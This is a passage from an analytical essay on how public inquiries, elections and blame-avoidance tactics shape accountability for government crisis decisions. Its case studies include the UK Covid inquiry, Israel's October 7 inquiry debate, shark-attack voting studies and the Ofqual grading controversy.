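| 9/11 Commission (US) | November 2002 | July 2004 | July 2004 | Yes |
| Corona Commission (Sweden) | June 2020 | December 2020 | February 2022 | Yes |
| Chilcot inquiry on Iraq (UK) | July 2009 | July 2016 | July 2016 | No |
| Covid-19 Inquiry (UK) | June 2022 | July 2024 | Planned for 2027 | No |

Sweden's government appointed its Corona Commission a few months into the pandemic, after opposition parties demanded one. In its first report, the commission found that the country had failed to protect old people in care homes, where many had died. It held this government and earlier ones responsible because they had known about the weaknesses. In its final report, the commission broadly approved of Sweden's reliance on advice instead of compulsory lockdowns, but found that the government should have taken tougher measures in February and March 2020 and had left too much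 to its public health agency. Voters could read all of the commission's findings more than six months before the September 2022 election.

The British inquiry into the Iraq war reported too late to help voters judge Tony Blair, who had left office nine years earlier. Gordon Brown announced the inquiry in June 2009, six years after the invasion, and expected it to take about a year, but it took seven. Its chairman, Sir John Chilcot, a retired civil servant, spent part of that time negotiating with officials over which of Blair's notes to President Bush he could publish, and letting the people he criticised respond. He found that Blair had presented the threat from Iraq with unjustified certainty, and that Britain had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options. He did not rule on whether the war was legal.

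The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has been quicker than Chilcot but much slower than Sweden's commission. Johnson announced it in May 2021, but it did not formally begin until June 2022. Its first report, in July 2024, found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic by planning mainly for influenza. The report came out two weeks after the Conservatives lost the general election. The second, in November 2025, covered the government's decisions and called them "too little, too late". It cited modelling which suggested that a lockdown one week earlier, on 16 March 2020, would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. It also found that earlier, milder restrictions might have made a lockdown unnecessary. By then the inquiry had cost nearly £200 million. Its work was divided into ten parts, with the last hearings scheduled for early 2026 and the last report for 2027.

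Slow inquiries are fairly common. IFSEC Global's *Exhaustive public inquiries undermined by “patchy” follow-up, says report* (2017) reports the Institute for Government's finding that one in seven British inquiries since 1990 had taken five years or longer. According to New Law Journal's *Lords slam lengthy inquiries* (2024), a House of Lords committee heard evidence that people had died before the inquiries concerning them ended.

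Some of the delay allows inquiries to gather better evidence. Hallett might never have seen Johnson's messages if she had needed to report within a year, and a commission working during a pandemic cannot count all the deaths. Sweden's commission dealt with this by reporting in stages, beginning with care homes, where a second wave was already killing people. Hallett also reports in stages, but her inquiry began two years after Sweden's.

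Delay harms accountability more than it harms preparation for rare events. A recommendation about pandemic planning published in 2027 will still be useful if the next pandemic comes in 2040, but by 2027 Johnson will have been out of office for five years. Lessons also become outdated when institutions change quickly. At an Institute for Government discussion of Chilcot, Lord Evans, a former head of the security service MI5, saw little point in reporting so long after the events, because most organisations would have changed by then.

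### Who chooses the investigators

Boris Johnson decided when the UK's Covid-19 inquiry would start, chose its chair, Heather Hallett, and approved its terms, although his own decisions were its main subject. Hallett still criticised him severely in her reports, so leaders who appoint an inquiry into their own decisions do not always get a lenient one. But this would have been hard to predict in 2021, and people who expect a whitewash may refuse to cooperate.

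Israel has spent three years arguing about a public inquiry. Under Israeli law, the government decides whether to set up a state commission of inquiry, but the president of the Supreme Court appoints its members. Earlier commissions used the independence this gave them. In 1983, one found that the defence minister, Ariel Sharon, bore personal responsibility for ignoring the danger that Lebanese militiamen would massacre Palestinians in two Beirut refugee camps. It recommended that he leave the post, and he did, although he stayed in the cabinet.

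Less than three weeks after Hamas killed more than 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu promised that everyone would have to answer for the failure after the war, "including me". *Netanyahu promised answers after Oct. 7* (Yonatan, 2026) reports that the former heads of the army, military intelligence and the domestic security service all came to support a state commission, as did the former defence minister. Netanyahu did not support one, and proposed instead that politicians from the governing coalition and the opposition choose the members of an inquiry.

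In July 2026 the coalition's bill for a six-member committee of inquiry into October 7 passed its first reading, while the opposition boycotted the vote and Netanyahu stayed away (Ettinger, 2026, *Oct. 7 political inquiry bill passes first reading as opposition boycotts*). The Knesset, Israel's parliament, would first have tried to appoint the panel with the support of 80 of its 120 members, which would have required both sides to agree. But the committee could have operated with only three of its six seats filled (The Jerusalem Post, *Gov't to High Court*).

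Letting politicians choose the investigators can work. The 9/11 Commission had five Republicans and five Democrats, chosen by the president and the parties' leaders in Congress, and its report was unanimous. But an even split reassures people only if both sides take their seats, and in Israel one side refused. Netanyahu's supporters also had a real grievance about the alternative, a panel appointed by the president of the Supreme Court. They were in open conflict with the court, and the justice minister had refused to recognise Yitzhak Amit as its president. Many of them would have distrusted any panel that Amit appointed.

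Israelis voted on 27 October 2026 without an official account of the 7 October attack. On 25 November the new Knesset gave preliminary approval, by 65 votes to 50, to a five-member state commission that would have to publish interim findings within a year. According to The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026), the bill needed three more readings. Miri Regev, a minister from Netanyahu's Likud party, accused its supporters of wanting to investigate soldiers instead of finding the truth.

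The bill came from the party of Gadi Eisenkot, Netanyahu's main rival. It would have Amit choose the inquiry's members and would start the investigation with the Gaza war of 2014. i24NEWS's *Eisenkot advances October 7 state inquiry bill amid unity government talks* (2026) reported that Likud wanted the investigation to go back to Israel's withdrawal from Gaza in 2005. The earlier date would spread the blame to governments that ruled before Netanyahu returned to power in 2009. Even with the later date, Eisenkot would have to answer for his own years commanding the army, from 2015 to 2019.

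On 4 December, during coalition talks, Netanyahu offered a state inquiry, according to i24NEWS's *Eisenkot aims to form government next week as Netanyahu offers state inquiry* (2026). The offer is a large concession if Amit appoints the members and the inquiry uses the period in the bill, and a much smaller one otherwise. Eisenkot has since told Israel's president that he has formed a government, which needs the Knesset's approval, according to CBS News' *Israeli opposition leader Gadi Eisenkot tells president* (2026).

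### What happens to the recommendations

The 9/11 Commission made 41 recommendations in July 2004, in the middle of a presidential campaign. Congress adopted the most prominent that December, creating a director of national intelligence to coordinate the spy agencies. The commission had dissolved by then, so its members raised private money and kept campaigning for the recommendations. In December 2005 they graded the government's progress on each one, giving 5 Fs, 12 Ds and a single A-minus. Congress passed a second large act on the recommendations in 2007, after Democrats won control. The commissioners also wanted Congress to simplify its own oversight of intelligence and homeland security, but it did very little about that.

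Few British public inquiries have anyone to press the government to act on their findings afterwards. In 2017 the Institute for Government found that only six of the 68 inquiries since 1990 had received dedicated follow-up from a parliamentary select committee. Ministers sometimes act without such pressure, but the institute's summary also called the implementation of findings "patchy".

The Institute for Government's *Parliament must help public inquiries deliver change* presents one of the six, the follow-up to the inquiry into Stafford Hospital, as a model. Patients at the hospital had suffered appalling neglect. After the inquiry, the health committee held its own investigation, and the health department published an interim plan within a month and a detailed one nine months later. *How government inquiries succeed* (Institute for Government, 2025) found that inquiries were taking longer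 and costing more, while governments still too often failed to deliver change.

A House of Lords committee reported in September 2024 that public inquiries fail chiefly because "there is no obligation on government to act", or even to give reasons for rejecting a recommendation, as quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *Peers criticise failure to follow up on public inquiry recommendations*. Successive governments had also failed to carry out reforms to inquiries that another Lords committee proposed in 2014. The 2024 committee called that failure "inexcusable", according to 5 Essex Chambers' *What's on the horizon for the conduct of Public Inquiries?* (2024).

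An inquiry's recommendation therefore lapses by default, as an Italian decree does if parliament does not convert it into law, but without any requirement for a vote. Ministers need some freedom to refuse, because inquiries do not have to fund their proposals and different inquiries can make conflicting recommendations. These are good reasons not to make recommendations binding, but ministers could still be required to answer them. The Lords committee asked for a permanent parliamentary committee to track what governments do about recommendations, according to UK Parliament's *Lords committee calls for major overhaul of public inquiries* (2024). If ministers had to explain each refusal to such a committee, they could still refuse recommendations but could no longer ignore them.

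The government replied in February 2025 that it valued inquiries, and promised a public record of recommendations, which will make inaction easier to find. In a Lords debate two months later, Philip Norton, who sat on the committee, still complained that governments often accept recommendations but nothing ensures they act on them, Civil Service World reported.

### Whether a report changes anyone's mind

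If people find a judge's inquiry more persuasive than a politician, a report that clears a minister would work as a kind of approval. Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2006), in *If They Get It Right*, tested this on 474 British people, who each read a newspaper-style story about an arthritis drug that the health department had approved and then been slow to withdraw.

In the first experiment, half the readers also learned that the minister had appointed a senior judge to investigate. They held the minister just as responsible as the other half did. In the second, readers saw a verdict that either cleared the department or criticised it. Some saw it presented as the judge's report. Others saw the same words presented as a speech, by the minister if the verdict cleared the department and by the leader of the opposition if it criticised the department.

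A critical verdict led people to assign more responsibility than a favourable one (7.7 versus 7.0 on a ten-point scale), but the judge's report had no greater effect than the speech. Readers found the judge more credible when he was critical, though, rating his critical report 6.2 out of 10 for credibility. His favourable report got 4.1, only slightly more than the 3.9 they gave the minister for clearing his own department.

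In 2003 Tony Blair's government appointed Lord Hutton to investigate the death of David Kelly, a weapons expert caught up in a row over the government's case for invading Iraq. Commentators praised Hutton's independence until January 2004, when his report largely cleared the government and many of them called it a whitewash.

The experiment could have missed a modest effect, because the groups averaged fewer than 70 people after Sulitzeanu-Kenan removed those who had misread the story. Readers also thought the critical verdict more accurate to begin with, and might have trusted a favourable report about a department that looked innocent. Still, the results suggest that a minister gains little public approval from an inquiry that clears him, and that a damning report persuades the public no more than a good speech by an opponent. Inquiries also do not seem to shorten scandals, since Sulitzeanu-Kenan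 found in *Scything the grass* (2007) that press coverage of 40 British events faded no faster after a minister appointed one.

### Learning, accountability and the public record

Inquiries appear better suited to learning lessons than to holding people accountable. The British statute forbids them to determine liability, and the 9/11 Commission wrote that its aim had "not been to assign individual blame". This restraint may have helped the commission's ten members agree, and their unanimity helped get the first act through Congress. Witnesses may also speak more freely to a body that cannot punish them.

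The argument is half right, because inquiries are often poor at teaching too. A government learns little from a report that takes seven years and is then ignored. Inquiries also meet most of Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, lacking only the possibility of consequences.

Defenders of inquiries reply that the public record is itself a consequence for the officials involved. Several hours of hostile questioning on live video is unpleasant for a serving official with a reputation to lose, and the prospect of it may make others more careful. It matters less to a former prime minister who already knows what his critics think. After Chilcot's 2.6-million-word report on the Iraq war, Blair held a long press conference in which he expressed sorrow but still defended the decision to invade.

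An inquiry's findings have more effect when another institution acts on them. Britain's health service gave infected blood to thousands of patients, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s, and an inquiry reported in May 2024 that officials and ministers had hidden the truth. The inquiry could not award compensation, but that autumn the government set aside £11.8 billion for the victims. An earlier inquiry found that British soldiers had committed crimes against Baha Mousa, an Iraqi hotel worker who died in their custody in 2003, but Williams notes that no prosecutions followed its report.

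Building the record can also hinder prosecution. The fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in June 2017. Witnesses from the companies that had refurbished the building threatened to stay silent, so the Attorney General promised not to use their answers to the inquiry to prosecute them. The police decided to wait for the final report, which came in September 2024, before asking prosecutors to bring charges. According to Williams, they had still not submitted the files in May 2026 and were promising to do so by September.

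## Whether voters can judge crisis decisions at the next election

A public inquiry can blame a leader but cannot remove one, while voters can remove a leader without giving reasons. Under Gross's model, voters can also ratify an official's lawbreaking by re-electing the official. This assumes voters can judge such decisions reasonably well.

Political scientists call it retrospective voting when people reward or punish office-holders for past conduct or results. Przeworski, Stokes and Manin (1999), in *Democracy, Accountability, and Representation*, contrast it with voting for a mandate, in which people choose between the parties' promises. Parties rarely make promises about unexpected crises, so voters can usually judge emergency decisions only by looking back.

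### Punishing the past and choosing for the future

In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (1999), the political scientist James Fearon defines accountability more simply than Bovens does. One person is accountable to another if the first is supposed to act on the second's behalf and the second can punish or reward the first for it. Fearon distinguishes two things voters might be doing: sanctioning poor performance, so that leaders behave well for fear of losing office, and selecting good types, meaning people who are competent and honest, or who want what the voters want.

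The two aims can conflict. Suppose a prime minister unlawfully locked up 500 people during a riot, and her opponent seems likely to wreck the public finances. A voter who wants to deter future prime ministers should vote against her, but one who wants the best government for the next four years should keep her if another riot is unlikely. On the usual reading of Fearon's argument, voters who care about the future will not carry out the threat to punish, and a prime minister who knows this has little to fear. Some economists reply that the arrests show she is the sort of leader who gives in to temptation, so both voters should reject her. That seems right about leaders who abuse power for their own ends, but less so about one who made an honest mistake that she won't repeat.

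To punish the prime minister for a crisis decision, voters have to know what she did, or at least see a result that depended heavily on it. They also have to separate her part from luck and from the decisions of other officials, who may be trying to shift the blame. To choose well between her and her opponent, they need to guess how he would behave in a crisis, though he may never have held office.

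Matsusaka (2025) found that American voters influence legislation mostly through whom they elect. Legislators usually share their district's ideology and follow it when they vote on bills, largely regardless of what their constituents want on the particular question. Fear of losing the next election seems to matter much less. If the same is true of leaders in a crisis, voters have most of their influence before it begins, when they choose who will be in charge.

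### Relief and preparation

Researchers can use natural disasters to study how voters judge leaders, because politicians do not choose where storms strike. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) studied more than 3,000 American counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They distinguished relief, such as payments to farmers who lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences and training for firefighters. They tracked each county over time and accounted for national swings between the parties.

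Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending. If that spending rose from $1 to $10 a person in a county, the party gained about 0.8 percentage points there, at about $27,000 per extra vote. Spending on preparedness was much better value but had no detectable effect on the vote. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of it prevented more than $7 of damage over the next four years and about $15 in the long run. These are averages for the projects the government chose, so a further project might have achieved less. Yet between 1985 and 2004 the government spent almost sixteen times as much on relief as on preparedness.

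Preparation may have won no votes because voters rewarded money they received themselves. Relief that went directly to individuals won votes, while relief for shared purposes such as clearing debris did not. This explains the result better than the possibility that preparation brings benefits only after the president has left office, because projects that the government started and finished within a single term won no votes either. A farmer who receives a cheque may vote for the president out of gratitude, without having formed any view of how the president handled the storm.

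*How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?* (Bechtel and Hainmueller 2011) measures how long voters' gratitude for flood relief lasted in Germany. In August 2002 the river Elbe and its tributaries flooded, about a month before a federal election that most people expected Chancellor Gerhard Schröder to lose. He sent 45,000 soldiers and set up a €7.1 billion relief fund, and many victims had received money by polling day. Bechtel and Hainmueller compared the 29 flooded districts with the rest of the country. Between 1994 and 1998 the vote for Schröder's Social Democrats had risen by the same amount in both groups, so it is reasonable to attribute a later difference to the flood and the response to it.

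Bechtel and Hainmueller estimate that relief after the 2002 Elbe flood raised the German Social Democrats' vote share in flooded districts by about 7 percentage points in that year's election. About 2 points of that gain remained in 2005, and by 2009 it was indistinguishable from zero. They think voters' gratitude is unlikely to last much longer in other cases, because this help was enormous, quick and easy to credit to the chancellor. The opposition had supported the same relief but had no federal money to hand out.

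A 7-point gain in 29 of 299 districts equals about two-thirds of a point nationally. This may have mattered, since Schröder's coalition won only four seats more than it needed for a majority. The study measured credit but not blame, and blame may last longer. But if blame fades at a similar rate, an inquiry that takes seven years will report after most voters have stopped caring about the decision it examines.

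### Sharks

Some researchers think that voters also punish leaders for bad luck. In the best-known example, Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels studied the summer of 1916, when sharks killed four people on or near the New Jersey coast. Holidaymakers fled, and three-quarters of the rooms at some resorts were empty in high season. That November, President Woodrow Wilson did about 3 points worse in the four beach counties than expected from his 1912 result there. Achen and Bartels called this blind retrospection, which means voters punishing leaders for pain whether or not the leaders caused it.

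Fowler and Hall (2017), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, collected data on all 97 recorded fatal shark attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012. On average, an attack reduced the vote for the president's party by half a percentage point in the county where it happened, too little to distinguish from chance. They also ran the New Jersey analysis on nearly 600 other combinations of state and election in which no shark had killed anyone. The gap between coastal and inland areas was at least as large as New Jersey's in 32 per cent of these and statistically significant in 27 per cent. Chance alone should produce a significant gap in about 5 per cent.

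In their reply, *Statistics as If Politics Mattered* (2018), Achen and Bartels said they had never claimed shark attacks in general sway elections. They argued that the 1916 attacks mattered because they ruined a season's trade and because people openly blamed Wilson, who was staying nearby. They also defended their choice of beach counties. Fowler and Hall had tried counting every coastal county as a beach county, including Hudson, which had docks instead of resorts, and this shrank the effect by a third.

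Achen and Bartels are right about Hudson County, but they have no good answer to the 600 comparisons. They say coastal and inland voters often differ for familiar reasons, and that Fowler and Hall never identified what else could have hurt Wilson on the Jersey Shore. But if coastal votes often shift differently from inland votes, the results from four counties in one election cannot show that sharks caused the difference this time.

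Their evidence about the weather is better. They found that across the twentieth century, voters tended to punish the president's party after droughts and very wet spells, though the effect varied a great deal. They also found two historical cases in which people suffered but voters did not punish the incumbent, whom nobody had explicitly blamed. Whether voters punish a government for a crisis may therefore depend on whether an opponent is willing to blame it, and opponents often hold back at first.

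### What a disaster can reveal

Even if voters punish leaders after disasters, they may be acting reasonably. Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2018) argue in *Learning about Voter Rationality* that a hurricane, though nobody can control it, shows voters whether the government maintained the levees.

Suppose voters think a governor has a two in three chance of being good at preparing for storms, while an unknown challenger has an even chance. If no hurricane comes, voters learn nothing and re-elect every governor. If one comes, they see how well each governor prepared and re-elect only the two-thirds who prepared well. A researcher would find that hurricanes cause a third of governors to lose their jobs, although no voter blamed a governor for the weather.

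In their mathematical model, whether this happens depends on *k*. The result that voters see is (*q* − *d*)^*k* plus random luck, where *q* is the leader's quality and *d* is the severity of the disaster. Suppose a good leader's quality is 10 and a bad leader's is 5. When *k* is 1, the good leader's result is better by 5 with or without a disaster, so sensible voters allow for the disaster and it has no effect on the election. When *k* is one half, the gap is about 0.9 in a quiet year but about 1.4 in a disaster of severity 4, so a disaster makes it easier to tell the leaders apart. This fits flood defences, which make little difference until there is a flood. When *k* is more than 1, a disaster shrinks the gap and hides the difference between the leaders. Earlier researchers had assumed that *k* was 1 because the mathematics was easier.

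The model also predicts that a disaster that reveals a leader's competence will help him if voters had rated him below the challenger, since he gets a chance to prove them wrong. Schröder's recovery in 2002 fits this prediction, though voters may simply have been grateful for the relief money. The model is less convincing for Wilson. Most scientists before 1916 believed that sharks did not attack people unprovoked, so no president could have prepared for the attacks, and they revealed little about his competence, except perhaps in how he responded.

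Healy and Malhotra's data allow a rough test. If disasters reveal how well a government prepared, counties that had received more preparedness money should have rewarded the president's party when a disaster struck, but they did not measurably do so. This is only modest evidence against the theory, because in two of the four elections tested, the earlier money had come from a president of the other party. Still, it suggests that voters learn less from a disaster than ideal voters would.

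### The pandemic

Voters have now had a chance to judge most governments' fast decisions in the Covid-19 pandemic. In Mexico, Castro Cornejo (2026) used a national survey from the 2021 election to study how people who had lost relatives or close friends to the virus judged the government's response. Among opposition supporters, the bereaved judged it more harshly than others did. Among supporters of Morena, the governing party, they did not, although Castro Cornejo considers the response problematic or even negligent. If a bereavement does not change how loyal supporters see their party's record, an inquiry report is unlikely to do so. This pattern also means that only some voters are likely to punish a government for its decisions, and in a polarised country they may be few.

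Morena was also one of the few governing parties to gain ground in 2024, after a campaign that focused on security, according to Good Morning America. Outside the Beltway's *Comparative Incumbencies* quotes a Financial Times report that governing parties lost ground in all ten major countries that voted that year and are tracked by one research database, the first time this had happened in almost 120 years of records. Alex Vines of Chatham House, a London think tank, told Fortune (2024) that the pattern held in African countries with strong democratic institutions, such as South Africa, Senegal and Botswana.

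These governments had made very different decisions about the virus, so if voters had been judging those decisions, some governments should have gained. The uniform losses look more like a reaction to rising prices, which hurt voters almost everywhere. Prices had risen partly because of pandemic policies, so voters may have been punishing some of those decisions indirectly, but they were not separating the good ones from the bad.

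New Zealand's Labour Party won 50 per cent of the vote in October 2020, when its strict border controls had kept the country almost free of Covid-19. Three years later it won 27 per cent. The controls had saved lives, but by then voters had moved on to other matters. In Sweden, Stefan Löfven, who had been prime minister through the worst of the pandemic, resigned in 2021. The commission's final report came out before the next election, but voters could no longer punish or reward him in person.

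### What elections cannot reach

A voter has one vote with which to judge everything the government has done. Suppose a president would win an election by 54 per cent to 46. Sixty per cent of voters think he was wrong to build secret prisons, and half of those are his own supporters. If one in ten of these supporters minds enough to switch to his opponent, he loses 3 points and still wins by 51 to 49, even though most voters think the prisons were wrong. Defeats are just as hard to interpret. In the American midterms of 2026, voters were angry about prices as well as the Iran war.

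Term limits remove the threat of losing the next election for some leaders. Przeworski and colleagues point out that, in theory, this could remove the threat from earlier terms too. Voters should expect a president to behave badly in a final term, and so refuse to grant it. The term before it then becomes the last, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. In practice voters often grant second terms, presumably because they think some leaders behave well without the threat, or because leaders care about their party and their reputation. George W. Bush signed both the immunity for telephone companies and the bank bailout in his last year, when he could not stand again, but his party could still lose the next election, and it did.

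Voters also cannot judge decisions they don't know about. Bush won re-election in November 2004, while his warrantless surveillance was still secret. The New York Times knew of the program before the election but held the story for more than a year at the government's request. His victory therefore doesn't show whether Americans approved of the surveillance, and by the time they learned of it, they could no longer vote for or against him.

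Some results of a crisis decision aren't known until after the next election. Americans voted 32 days after Congress passed the 2008 financial bailout, and the last investment was repaid 15 years later. An election held soon after a crisis may also take place while the crisis has temporarily raised support for the leader, before critics have begun to speak.

The people a decision harms most may be unable to vote at the next election because they are foreigners, prisoners, children or not yet born. In a pandemic, many of them will have died. More frequent elections would let voters respond sooner when a secret comes out late, but these people still could not vote.

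### Can re-election ratify an act?

Gross says re-election counts as approval only if the act was a major issue in the campaign, which rules out the surveillance program and most smaller abuses. But nobody has the authority to decide afterwards whether an issue was major, and the winner will always be tempted to claim that it was. The ballot also gives voters no way to reject the act while keeping the leader. Private law would hardly accept a general vote of confidence in an agent as informed approval of one particular sale.

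Lincoln's re-election in 1864 is among the strongest examples in American history for Gross's argument. The military arrests were public by then and the Democratic platform condemned them, yet Lincoln won 55 per cent of the vote. But the same platform called the war a failure and demanded a ceasefire, so voters who disliked the arrests but wanted to win the war had no party that clearly represented both views. The rebel states, which Lincoln's measures had affected most, did not take part in the election.

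A referendum would be a fairer test than an election because voters can judge a single act, as they did with Stockholm's congestion charge. A majority could still excuse what an official did to a minority. In most emergencies, a referendum would also be too slow to be held before the official acts, but Gross's model requires only a later verdict.

Lincoln's reelection did not settle whether his measures had been legal. The Supreme Court later ruled against his military trials of civilians in the Milligan case.

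## How officials avoid blame

Officials often try to make it hard for voters and inquiries to find out who made a crisis decision. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains.

Suppose a minister changes a benefit so that 900 households gain £100 a year and 100 households lose £500. Together the households are £40,000 a year better off. But if one gainer in 30 votes for her because of the change and half the losers vote against her, she wins 30 votes and loses 50.

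Weaver could draw on several studies suggesting that people react more strongly to losses than to gains. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported in 1984 that most students in one group refused to bet $10 on a coin toss if they stood to win less than $30. Howard Bloom and Douglas Price found in 1975 that American voters punished the president's party in congressional elections when incomes fell, but did not reward it when incomes rose.

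However, according to Wenzelburger (2014), in *Blame avoidance, electoral punishment and the perceptions of risk*, governments that cut welfare do not seem to lose votes systematically. Voters may be more forgiving than Weaver thought, or governments may cut welfare only when they have found a way to escape blame. Election results can't easily settle this, because they look much the same whether a politician avoided blame or nobody wanted to blame them.

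Christopher Hood, a political scientist at Oxford, sorted the methods into three types in *The Blame Game* (2011). Officials can change how a decision looks, make another body responsible for it, or follow procedures that leave no individual to blame. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) also distinguish between avoiding blame before anything has gone wrong and avoiding it afterwards. Avoiding blame beforehand can do more damage because it can change the decision itself.

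### Changing how a decision looks

Presentation includes choosing when to release bad news, which works only if nobody notices the timing. On 11 September 2001 Jo Moore, an adviser to Britain's transport secretary, emailed colleagues that it was "a very good day to get out anything we want to bury". The email leaked a month later, and she resigned the following February after a further row.

On 4 November 2020 the Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, announced that farmers must kill all the country's mink, about 15 million animals, because a mutated form of the Covid virus had spread from mink to people and might make vaccines less effective. The government had the power to order this only on infected farms and those nearby. Within days Frederiksen apologised to parliament and described the order as a mistake made in a hurry. Her food minister resigned on 18 November. In December, when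 nearly all the mink were dead, parliament passed a law giving the government the power to order a nationwide cull.

A commission of inquiry reported in June 2022 that Denmark's 2020 mink cull had no legal basis. It found that Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen's announcement of the cull had been grossly misleading, but that she had not known it was. A majority in parliament reprimanded her, and that November her party won its best election result in two decades.

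Her account may well be true. But once she presented the order as an honest mistake, the main question was what she had known. The commission could not read her text messages from the time because her phone had deleted them automatically after 30 days.

### Making someone else responsible

Weaver noted that politicians who fear blame may give up power even when they could use it to win credit. In 1972, for example, the US Congress tied future rises in Social Security benefits to prices. This spared members some awkward votes, but they lost the chance to vote for popular increases.

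A minister can also keep control of a policy's aim and leave the unpopular part to an agency. In March 2020 Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, cancelled England's school exams because of the pandemic. He directed the exams regulator, Ofqual, to make sure pupils still got grades and to keep the spread of grades similar to earlier years. Ofqual used a statistical model that relied heavily on each school's past results. On 13 August pupils learned that the model had lowered nearly 40 per cent of the A-level grades their teachers had proposed. Universities use these grades to choose students. After four days of protests, the government and Ofqual switched to the teachers' grades.

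Boris Johnson, the prime minister, blamed a "mutant algorithm". The head of Ofqual resigned and the government removed the education department's top civil servant, while Williamson kept his job for another year. Ofqual deserved criticism for how it spread the reductions, because small classes, which are more common in private schools, mostly kept their teachers' grades. But teachers had proposed far higher grades than in earlier years, so any model that followed Williamson's instruction would have lowered many of them.

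### Deciding so that nobody decided

Hood's third family of strategies includes following a protocol, which lets an official blame whoever wrote it, and deciding in a group, whose members can all blame each other. In the Australian state of Victoria, one group was so loose that a judge could not find any decision it had made.

On 27 March 2020, Australia's leaders agreed to quarantine returning travellers in hotels from the following night. InDaily Queensland's *Scathing report into hotel quarantine debacle may fuel class actions* (2020) describes how Victoria came to use private security guards. The state's police chief, Graham Ashton, said he would prefer guards, with police as back-up. Someone relayed his view to a meeting that afternoon, where nobody discussed it or objected.

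The virus then spread from hotel guests to staff and into the community, which set off the state's second wave (The New Daily, 2020). O'Brien and Boreham, in *Vic hotel quarantine inquiry unable to identify single source of fatal decision*, report a toll of more than 18,000 infections and 800 deaths.

Victoria's state government appointed Jennifer Coate, a retired judge, to lead the COVID-19 Hotel Quarantine Inquiry. Her final report in December 2020 called the decision to use private security guards an "orphan" because no person or department claimed responsibility for it. She thought police would have been a better choice. NZ Herald quotes her as saying that everyone involved "vigorously disputed the possibility they could have played a part".

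Nobody seems to have planned this confusion. The officials had about a day to set up the programme, and each probably assumed that someone else had settled the matter, as British officials did with the fire service regulations in 1941. But when the programme failed, the confusion protected them as well as a deliberate strategy could have. The health minister did resign, after the premier, Daniel Andrews, told the inquiry that she was accountable for the programme. Andrews won another election in 2022.

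### Whether it works

In *Avoiding Blame* (1990), Kathleen McGraw tested how people respond to politicians' explanations. She distinguished excuses from justifications. A minister making an excuse admits the harm but denies that it was all her doing, for example by saying that she inherited the problem. A minister offering a justification accepts responsibility but denies that she did wrong, for example by saying that her policy was the fairest one available. In these experiments and those in *Managing Blame* (1991), people were generally more satisfied by appeals to fairness or conscience than by pleas of ignorance or claims that others shared the responsibility.

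More recent survey experiments in *The Public Costs of Claiming and Deflecting Blame in Managing Crises* (2022) had similar results. Elected executives who accepted blame for a crisis kept more support than those who deflected it, mainly because people thought them better leaders. One reason politicians still deflect blame so often may be that they hope voters will never connect them to the crisis, whereas people in an experiment already know about the crisis and who was in charge. Accepting blame can also be a tactic that carries little risk when nobody will demand a resignation, and Frederiksen's apology did her little lasting harm.

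There is some evidence that delegation protects ministers from blame. In Sulitzeanu-Kenan's experiment on the arthritis drug, readers rated the drug-safety agency's responsibility at 8.05 out of 10, the health department's at 7.11 and the minister's at 6.05. He considered this preliminary support, but it is weak because the story placed the failure mainly in the agency, so readers may have judged responsibility correctly.

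People's loyalties also affect whom they are willing to blame. In an experiment about the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, Republicans tended to find blame most credible when it fell on the FBI, then part of a Democratic administration (LSE, 2014). Shifting blame to an agency probably works best with people who already distrust it.

Sulitzeanu-Kenan's study of press coverage did not support critics' frequent accusation that politicians appoint inquiries to get scandals out of the news. He thinks the critics' mistake is understandable because ministers tend to appoint inquiries into the most heavily reported events, often within a day or two, and coverage of those events falls steeply whatever ministers do.

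*Reflection in the Shadow of Blame* (2010) examines when British ministers appoint inquiries. It compares events from 1984 to 2003 that led to an inquiry with a random sample from 620 others, where newspapers reported calls for an inquiry but ministers did not appoint one. Heavy press coverage made an inquiry more likely, and blame that fell on the minister made one less likely. The government's popularity also affected the choice.

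Ministers therefore seem most reluctant to appoint an inquiry when their own conduct most needs investigating. The comparison can't rule out every innocent explanation, since Parliament or the police may already have been looking into some of the cases closest to ministers. But the comparison matters more than the experiments, because ministers who don't appoint an inquiry avoid any blame it might have assigned. Leaders who can't refuse an inquiry may still try to control it, as the Israel Democracy Institute thought the Israeli government was doing when it planned to set up its own.

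### Careful officials and slow ones

Fear of blame can be useful, because an official who expects hostile questions has a reason to check the law, ask for advice and keep a record of it.

Written records may not show why officials made a decision. Victorian officials and their contractors gave the hotel quarantine inquiry more than 70,000 documents. According to The Mandarin's *Vic hotel quarantine inquiry report takes aim at DHHS*, none contained a reason, written at the time, for putting private guards in charge. Officials who write to protect themselves tend to record what they were told and whom they copied in. Recording a reason is riskier because someone may later show that it was a bad one.

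Fear of blame can also slow a response. In 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a flu pandemic that turned out milder than many had feared, and critics accused it of exaggerating. WHO did not declare the Ebola epidemic in west Africa an international emergency until 8 August 2014, about two months after its staff first discussed doing so. In emails obtained by the Associated Press, senior officials worried that a declaration would anger the affected countries and hurt their economies. The criticism over flu may have made them even more cautious. The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people, though nobody can say how many an earlier declaration would have saved.

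Fear of blame can also make officials hasty if they expect more blame for a disaster than for an unnecessary precaution. If the new vaccines had failed against the mink virus, voters would have found it hard to forgive a prime minister who had waited for a legal opinion. The fear pushes officials away from whichever mistake people are more likely to notice, so it does not reliably make them careful.

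### Making blame harder to shift

Britain has a procedure that identifies the decision-maker without causing much delay. The top civil servant in each department answers personally to Parliament for its spending. If he or she thinks a plan is poor value for money, the minister can go ahead only by giving a written order, known as a ministerial direction, which the government normally publishes. In May 2020 the business department's top civil servant asked for one before the government guaranteed quick loans, made with very few checks, to small firms. The minister, Alok Sharma, gave it, and the scheme opened on 4 May. The direction did not stop fraudsters from taking a good deal of the money, but it lets anyone look up who chose to go ahead.

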